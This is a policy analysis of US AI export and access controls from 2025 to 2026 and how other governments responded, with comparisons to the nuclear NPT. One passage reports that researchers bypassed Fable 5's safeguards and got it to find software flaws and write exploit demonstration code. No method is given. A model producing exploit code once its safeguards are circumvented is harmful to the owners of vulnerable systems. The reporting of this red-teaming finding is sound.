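Bargaining power is also uneven within the lower tier. The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea supply things the chip industry cannot easily replace, so they could demand a vote or a licence in return for enforcing export controls. Most African and Latin American countries have no such leverage over AI and would have to bargain as a group. If the leaders made concessions only to the suppliers they needed, those suppliers would form a middle tier, and the states below it would lose their strongest potential allies.

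## AI access controls in practice and the response of other states

The United States has twice sorted foreigners by how much advanced AI they may have, both times without negotiating with the countries concerned. In January 2025 it divided the world's chip buyers into three groups. In June 2026 it barred all foreigners from two models made by the American company Anthropic. Neither measure lasted, but the reactions to them are the closest available thing to direct evidence of how states would respond to a hierarchy in AI.

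### Three groups of countries

The US Commerce Department's export control office announced the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, on 13 January 2025, a week before Donald Trump succeeded Joe Biden as president. Earlier rules had restricted chip sales to China and other countries of concern. The new rule required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere, with exemptions for some countries and limits for others.

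Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, said in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) that the rule ensured "frontier AI training infrastructure remains in the United States and closely allied countries".

| Group | Members | Advanced chips | Weights of the strongest closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
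| Allies and partners | The United States, Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan | No licence needed if the buyer's parent company was also from this group | No licence needed |
| Middle group | Most other countries, including India, Brazil, Israel, Singapore and Poland | Licences up to a national allocation, with separate allowances for approved data centres | Normally refused, though companies from the top group could run their own models there |
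| Restricted countries | China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and others under an American arms embargo | Normally refused | Normally refused |

According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025), the official reasons for favouring the top group were that its governments had measures against diversion (resale to forbidden users) and that their economies encouraged companies to make good use of AI. A simpler pattern, according to The Diplomat, was that all 18 members had sided with Washington on China, especially over export controls.

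A military alliance with the United States did not guarantee a place in the top group under US export controls on AI chips. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) lists 17 EU members outside that group, among them Poland, Portugal, Greece and the three Baltic states. Fourteen of the 17 belong to NATO, while Ireland, which is neutral, was in the top group.

### What the middle group could obtain

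An ordinary country in the middle group was allocated the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips up to 2027. Takshashila Institution's *Do the AI Diffusion Rules mean India cannot get more than 50,000* (2025) explains that India could have doubled this by signing an agreement with the US government. Officials would normally approve licences until a country used up its allocation and refuse them afterwards. The Diplomat compared the 50,000 figure with the 100,000 chips in a single data centre belonging to Elon Musk's xAI.

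But the allocation was not a ceiling on all the chips in a country. A customer could buy roughly 1,700 a year without a licence or any effect on the total. Larger data centre operators could apply for one of two kinds of approved status:

- A company from the middle group could become a "national" validated user if it met American security standards. It could then buy the equivalent of up to 320,000 chips by the end of 2027 for each country where it had approval.
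- A company from the top group could become a "universal" validated user and build almost anywhere. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the top group and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep at least half at home.

An American company with a million chips could therefore have put up to 70,000 of them in India without using any of India's allocation. India could have hosted a lot of computing power, but much of it would have belonged to American companies or been subject to American conditions.

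The conditions covered how the chips were used as well as where they were located. Morrison Foerster notes that the government set the quotas for national validated users one generation behind what it thought the most advanced models would need. The Diplomat reports that those users also could not train frontier models on their chips, and that cloud companies could not let customers from the middle group train such models on rented chips. According to the rule, the middle group would be able to develop "any AI models short of the frontier".

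The control on model weights worked similarly. It covered closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations, but exempted open-weight models and any closed model weaker than the best open one. Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, said the threshold would "move up automatically as the frontier moves", according to Nextgov's *Commerce announces new export control on US AI products* (2025). The middle group's access would have grown, but it would never have caught up with the top group's.

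The Diplomat called this a "two-tiered world order" and predicted that it would fail. Days after the announcement, the Chinese company DeepSeek released an open model that the magazine judged comparable to the best. DeepSeek had trained it on just over 2,000 chips of a type made to comply with American sanctions. On that evidence, a limit of 50,000 chips would hardly have stopped a country from training a good model. The limit would have mattered more for serving a whole population or running many experiments, which both take far more chips than one training run.

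### Complaints from Europe and India

The European Commission objected on the day of the announcement. In *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič*, it called the EU "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk" and asked that the EU be able to buy chips without limits. The Lithuanian Foreign Ministry's *Joint Statement of the Foreign Affairs Ministers of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania* warned of "artificial divisions" in the single market. DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, complained that the rule treated NATO allies unequally.

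In these statements, no one objected to ranking buyers by the risk they posed. The Commission argued that no EU member should be ranked as a risk. Governments had practical reasons to complain, since a company choosing between Germany and Poland for a large data centre would have had an extra reason to choose Germany. In *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* (2025), the Polish foreign policy institute PISM expected Poland to notice no short-term effect but thought the limits could eventually hamper its work on advanced models.

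At a discussion that the Carnegie Endowment reported in April 2025, the predominant view was that the AI Diffusion Framework would make it harder for American companies to build AI infrastructure and develop models in India. India and the United States had recently agreed to pursue both goals in a technology partnership. According to Takshashila Institution's *The AI Diffusion Framework Was Repealed. What Does This Mean For India?* (2025), the limits would have driven talent and investment from India to the top group.

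China was in the bottom group and already faced tight controls. Xinhua's *China firmly opposes U.S. restrictions on AI exports* (2025) reports that China's commerce ministry complained of obstacles to "third parties engaged in normal trade with China". The ministry presented the rule as a problem for the middle group too, which was accurate and useful to Chinese exporters.

### The withdrawal in May 2025

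Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule. On 13 May the Trump administration said it would withdraw the rule and told its officials not to enforce it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the rule would have damaged relations with dozens of countries "by downgrading them to second-tier status".

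An American government had thus accepted, at least in public, that formal tiers harm diplomatic relations. In the same announcement, it said the rule would have stifled American innovation and burdened companies with paperwork. Chip and AI executives had lobbied against the rule, and the new administration had its own reasons to reject its predecessor's policy. Foreign complaints probably helped, but it is unclear whether they would have succeeded without the companies' lobbying.

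The administration continued to restrict China. In the same announcement, it issued guidance on the risks of using Chinese AI chips, including some of Huawei's Ascend chips, and of letting American chips be used to train Chinese models. Eight months later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed one restriction, replacing a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review for sales of certain chips to China.

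### The order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its newest model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and the company gave it only to a small number of trusted organisations to defend against cyberattacks. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 can find and exploit software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts.

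Three days later, Anthropic received an order from the Commerce Department. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says it had to cut off every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, and Americans also lost access for the next two weeks.

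The government used an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence without setting a general rule. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the government cited two legal grounds: a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation on goods that might reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia.

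Mayer Brown thought the concern about foreign intelligence services had some factual basis, but called it unprecedented to apply these grounds to every foreigner in the world. The letter also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although the department had said in advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. A customer with staff in Canada sued, arguing that the order exceeded the government's powers.

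Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model. The order distinguished far less between countries than the 2025 framework, which had put Britain, Japan and 16 others in the top group. It treated citizens of those countries the same as Russians. Britain's AI Security Institute had even helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's release.

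A report by Amazon researchers had prompted the order. They had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws, and that every model Anthropic tested could write the same code. If so, the order denied foreigners capabilities they could get from a Chinese model. Anthropic wanted to resume selling Fable 5, so its account is not neutral, but the claim is specific enough for others to check.

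Some observers doubted that nonproliferation was the whole motive. In February, Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after a dispute over military uses, and the Pentagon had declared the company a supply chain risk. Dean Ball, a former Trump administration adviser quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026), could not tell whether the order was an attack on the company or extreme caution about security. He was astonished that a government willing to sell advanced chips to China would keep Britain from using the best American models. Others thought Anthropic had invited the order by advertising how dangerous Mythos was.

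### How access came back

On 26 June the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, exempted "certain trusted partners" from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Anthropic described them as American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. The exemption covered the partners' foreign employees and Anthropic's own. According to Mayer Brown, another developer, at the government's request, released its newest models the same day, first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government.

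The Commerce Department ended the order on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, *United States government adopted export control directive to suspend access*, 2026), and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. It had a new filter that Anthropic says blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also refuses more harmless requests. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026).

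Anthropic initially restored access to Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations, and was still discussing with the US government how to extend it to other partners at home and abroad. It promised designated US government partners early access to future models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with computing time for testing and research. In its announcement, Anthropic made no similar promise to allied governments.

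After eighteen days, a voluntary arrangement replaced formal control, but it still gave users different levels of access. Americans defending critical systems got the strongest cyber capabilities first. Ordinary customers, American or foreign, got a model that refuses most cyber requests, and trusted foreign organisations had to wait while a company and a government other than their own decided on their access. Unlike non-nuclear states under the NPT, these organisations had no treaty article setting out the restrictions on them.

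Anthropic objected to how the government had acted. It said the state should be able to block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", and later asked for rules that apply equally to all frontier developers. Such rules would protect companies from arbitrary treatment but would not by themselves give foreign governments any say.

### The rules in force in December 2026

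The administration promised a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, and the new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It formally cancelled the old one, which it described as having "never been enforced", according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

| What is restricted | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Advanced chips for about 40 countries, including China | Licence required, as before |
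| Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil | Licence newly required, unless the user is an American company that meets reporting rules |
| Advanced chips for the United Arab Emirates | Licence required, except between approved entities |
| Advanced chips for any data centre that rents substantial computing power to companies from China or other embargoed countries | Licence required anywhere in the world |
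| Model weights | The control created in 2025 no longer exists |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | The June order no longer applies; Anthropic sets the limits, in consultation with the government on Mythos 5 |

Chinese companies that could not buy American chips could often rent them in third countries, a gap the rule on data centres is meant to close. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that such arrangements must not circumvent existing restrictions. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, an American measure of computing power, or about 750 H100 chips. Operators that already serve such customers above the limit must get a licence within 90 days of the rule's effective date or face future export restrictions.

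American lawyers disagree with the government about whether it has this power. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that officials used to say renting out computing capacity was not an export, and that they had supported a bill in Congress to give them authority over it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls some of the government's claims about earlier data centre deals contestable.

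The new system has no national quotas, but Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) compares it in its title with the rule it replaced. Under both, Washington decides which countries to trust. Washington says the five newly listed countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", and National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that officials have a mechanism for adding others.

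Under the exemption, American companies rank above local ones within each country. An American cloud company can bring chips into São Paulo without a licence if it reports them, while a Brazilian competitor there needs one. There is a fair security argument for this, since American officials can supervise an American company more easily. But the exemption also gives that company a commercial advantage, and Brazil, which has complained about the NPT's imbalance for decades, is unlikely to overlook it.

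Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that chip designers based in Israel cannot qualify as "authorized", so they face disruption unless the US government has already approved them individually. As in 2025, Israel's close security relationship with Washington did not guarantee it a high rank.

### What other governments have done

Governments did much less about these controls than their statements might suggest. The European Parliament scheduled a debate on the framework for February 2025, but no resolution. The EU has a law to support its own chip industry, which Parliament adopted in 2023, before the framework. The framework may have strengthened the case for spending more on that industry, but its effect is hard to separate from that of competition with American and Asian manufacturers.

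India is a better test because it acted both before and after the withdrawal. Its government was buying chips for a national computing programme, and its technology minister, Ashwani Vaishnaw, spoke of producing Indian AI chips by 2029. The Takshashila Institution thought his remarks could be a response to American attempts to control the technology. It also thought that once the rule was withdrawn, Indian companies could buy all the chips they needed and the government could turn to other priorities.

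India kept negotiating with Washington at the same time. Business Today (2026) presents an interim trade deal of February 2026 as protection for India's AI plans, after India had worried about being "almost Tier-2". India had refused to join the NPT because its terms were unequal, and then spent decades outside nuclear trade. With AI, it sought better terms from the United States while reducing its dependence on US supply.

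A government that fears being cut off would want domestic chips even if it thought the controls were fair. The June order gave every ally a new reason for that fear, because a model used by companies around the world became unavailable in one evening over a dispute that did not involve their governments. Domestic AI protects against that risk. Building it is a protest against the controls only if a government spends much more than the risk justifies, and India's plans do not show such spending.

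In Malaysia, by contrast, the trade minister said in November 2026, days before the new American rule appeared, that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. This would help Washington detect diverted chips. Malaysia has a large data centre industry that runs on American chips, and it may have to be more open to keep that industry. The announcement shows compliance, or at least an attempt to look compliant, but gives little indication of whether Malaysians think the rules are fair.

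China has tried to attract the countries that American controls restrict. In late 2024, before the AI Diffusion Rule appeared, its foreign ministry published a plan to help other states, especially developing ones, with AI training, infrastructure and models. It has since offered open-source AI to its partners in BRICS, a group that includes Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. China also alleges that talk of AI safety masks a policy of containment.

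China's charge has some support. American officials said openly in 2025 that they wanted to keep frontier training in friendly countries and extend American leadership. But they also cited cyberattacks and biological weapons, and Anthropic's claims for Mythos 5 suggest that at least the concern about cyberattacks has some basis. China would gain from weaker controls whether or not safety required them, so its accusation is poor evidence of what third countries believe.

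The Diplomat predicted that many states would hesitate over China's offer at first, because Chinese chips were worse and in short supply, and a country that cooperated too closely with China might lose access to American ones. It also predicted that the offer would become more attractive as Chinese chips improved. The worst outcome for Washington would be a supplier good enough to make leaving the American system practical, since controls on chips would then restrain only the countries that chose to stay.

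Some governments want more control. Finland and Norway, both in the top group in 2025, have called for control of frontier models. Small, rich countries that depend on foreign models could want this because they fear misuse or because they want a say over systems they did not build, but in either case they accept that somebody should restrict the technology.

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on AI. Because they are rivals, any channel for discussing accidents is worthwhile, and other countries would benefit if it prevented one. The two governments would also form the upper tier of most conceivable AI nonproliferation regimes. The United States and the Soviet Union likewise began their work on the NPT in private talks, and showed other states a draft only after settling most of what mattered to them. The AI dialogue is still far from producing a draft,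 so other states have nothing to accept or reject yet.

### Lost legitimacy or ordinary interest

Governments that reject the hierarchy in principle and governments that only want chips would both complain about unequal access, but they should act differently once the terms change. A government that objects in principle should still object after its own rank improves, and it should be slower to help enforce the rules, even when helping would be easy. One that only wanted chips should lose interest in the issue once it gets them.

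| Response | Ordinary interest | Lost legitimacy |
|---|---|---|
| EU objections in 2025 | Strong: investment, chip supply and the single market | Some: unequal treatment of allies offended governments that barely felt the limits |
| India's domestic chips and trade deal | Strong: secure supply and bargaining power | Weak: India sought closer ties with the supplier |
| Malaysia's disclosure rule | Strong: continued access to American chips | None visible |
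| China's open-source offer and its charge of containment | Strong: users, influence and weaker controls | Cannot tell: China gains from the charge either way |
| Finnish and Norwegian call for control | Plausible: safety and a say over foreign models | Weak: they support restriction in principle |

The Baltic statement comes closest to a complaint about status. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania have small AI industries, and 50,000 chips each would have been very generous for countries of their size. Their foreign ministers still objected. But even they said they were ready to work with Washington and asked for a higher place within the existing ranking.

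Governments' dissatisfaction with their rank can still weaken a regime. If every government in the middle group pushes for promotion, the leading state must either promote so many that the controls stop working or keep disappointing its friends. The Trump administration avoided this choice in 2025 by withdrawing the tiers before they had any effect. Its November 2026 rule raises the choice again for five countries but leaves alone most of the others that complained in 2025, which should keep the number of aggrieved governments small for a while.

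The two cases also provide little evidence about compliance. The government withdrew the 2025 framework two days before companies had to comply. The June order bound one company, which obeyed within hours. Foreign governments never had to choose between enforcing these rules and defying them. The November rule may eventually require that choice, since it relies on data centre operators abroad to check who their customers are, and the Commerce Department has said it will monitor for countries that tolerate evasion.

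### What a treaty would change

The largest difference between these controls and the NPT is that the states affected by the controls did not consent to them. Latvia did not sign the 2025 framework, and no British minister agreed that Britons should lose access to Fable 5. A treaty can bind only the states that accept it, so its drafters would have to find out what Latvia and Britain wanted and offer them some of it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a closer nuclear counterpart to unilateral controls, because its members decide what to sell without giving buyers a vote.

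Unilateral controls could therefore have caused more resentment than a treaty would. Excluded states got no guaranteed benefits, no voice in the rules and no promise of restraint from the United States. They also gained little of the assurance about their neighbours' restraint that draws states to the NPT. If India had accepted American chip quotas, it would have had no promise of restraint from Pakistan or China, and China had its own chips and models. A well-designed agreement would remove, or at least reduce, several of the objections states raised to the controls.

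They could also make resistance look milder than it would be under a treaty. A government cannot refuse to ratify an export rule, so it lacked the easiest way to reject unequal terms. It could expect a new administration, a lawsuit or a better chip to solve the problem before it had to take drastic action. Companies from the favoured country were also lobbying on its side. A treaty meant to last for decades would remove most of those hopes and give governments more reason to fight over their rank before signing, as Italy and West Germany fought over the NPT's duration.

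Consent would not necessarily be freely given, either. A state that relies on American chips might sign because it feared losing them, and would then have a legal duty as well as a grievance. But unlike the countries in the middle group, whose consent nobody sought, it would at least have had the chance to bargain, and the leading states would have had to concede something for its signature.

American conduct in these cases may affect such a negotiation. Between January 2025 and November 2026 the United States announced three tiers, withdrew them, cut off all foreigners' access to two models, restored access to one of them for everyone, and then named five more countries as diversion risks. A government offered guaranteed access to American AI in return for not building its own will want to know who could revoke the guarantee and how quickly. After June 2026 it is likely to ask for something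 that nobody can switch off from abroad, such as chips on its own territory or a copy of the model weights.
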